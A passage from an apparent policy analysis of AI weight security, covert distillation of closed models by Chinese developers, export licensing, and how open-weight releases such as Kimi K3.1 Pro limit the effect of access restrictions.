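American companies don't seem ready to stop a determined government from stealing their weights. Toner cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that leading developers could make many security improvements immediately, but that others would take large investments over a longer period. In October 2026 Parrack still relied on that report to argue that the companies were not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need government help.

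Known thefts have mostly involved assets other than a leading model's weights. Toner describes three such cases: a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications, the theft of information about Google's AI chips, and the breach at Mercor, where hackers took four terabytes of data. These cases show that both outsiders and employees have obtained closely guarded material. Toner therefore recommends measures that protect against several kinds of threat, such as better monitoring for misuse and closer vetting of staff. A company that assigned its security team only to preventing distillation might protect its model's outputs but neglect the weights.

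The US government has begun to treat weights as something to control in their own right. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for Mythos and Fable, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Licensing can stop a company from deliberately exporting a model, but it does not prevent theft.

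### When someone releases a strong open-weight model

Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a release limits what every other restriction can achieve. In the example, closing off A and B would have gained three months before C existed, but gains one month now that C is available. The same limit applies to identity checks, hidden reasoning, information sharing and sanctions, however well they work, because a blocked follower can always use C.

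Releasing a model's weights can also pass on skills it learned from a closed model. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, when it was probably the best open-weight model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A few days earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling Claude Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Lambert doubts that Fable contributed much. But if K3 did learn from any Claude model, other developers can now get some of the same skills from K3 without an Anthropic account. CNAS worries that if one Chinese company gets past the restrictions, all the others can then distil its model freely.

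These substitutes are good but uneven. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight release a closed model had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Other tests put K3.1 Pro further behind, especially in science, so distilling it may work well for software but poorly for research.

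An open-weight model also becomes less useful as the frontier advances. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open-weight model had appeared. Other restrictions can therefore achieve more as the model ages, until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. Keeping followers away from good teachers would require stopping a series of releases by developers in several countries.

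American policy partly works against restricting access to models. Fedasiuk wants the government to support American open-weight models with computing time and advance purchases, so that businesses have an alternative to Kimi and Qwen. If that succeeded, Chinese developers could lawfully distil the new models too. This is consistent with his view that distilling open models is fair, but it conflicts with any plan to hold Chinese developers back by denying them models to distil.

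K3.1 Pro can't replace closed models as a source for Moonshot, which already has it. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind Moonshot's own on Raschka's measure, so Moonshot would learn less from it than a weaker developer would. A complete block on closed models could therefore hurt Moonshot more than the companies that learn from Kimi. If Moonshot's next model came out later or weaker as a result, those companies would suffer too. In the example, a weaker successor to C might raise the delay from 7 months to 8, which would double the gain from closing A and B to two months. This further delay would take at least one generation of models to appear.
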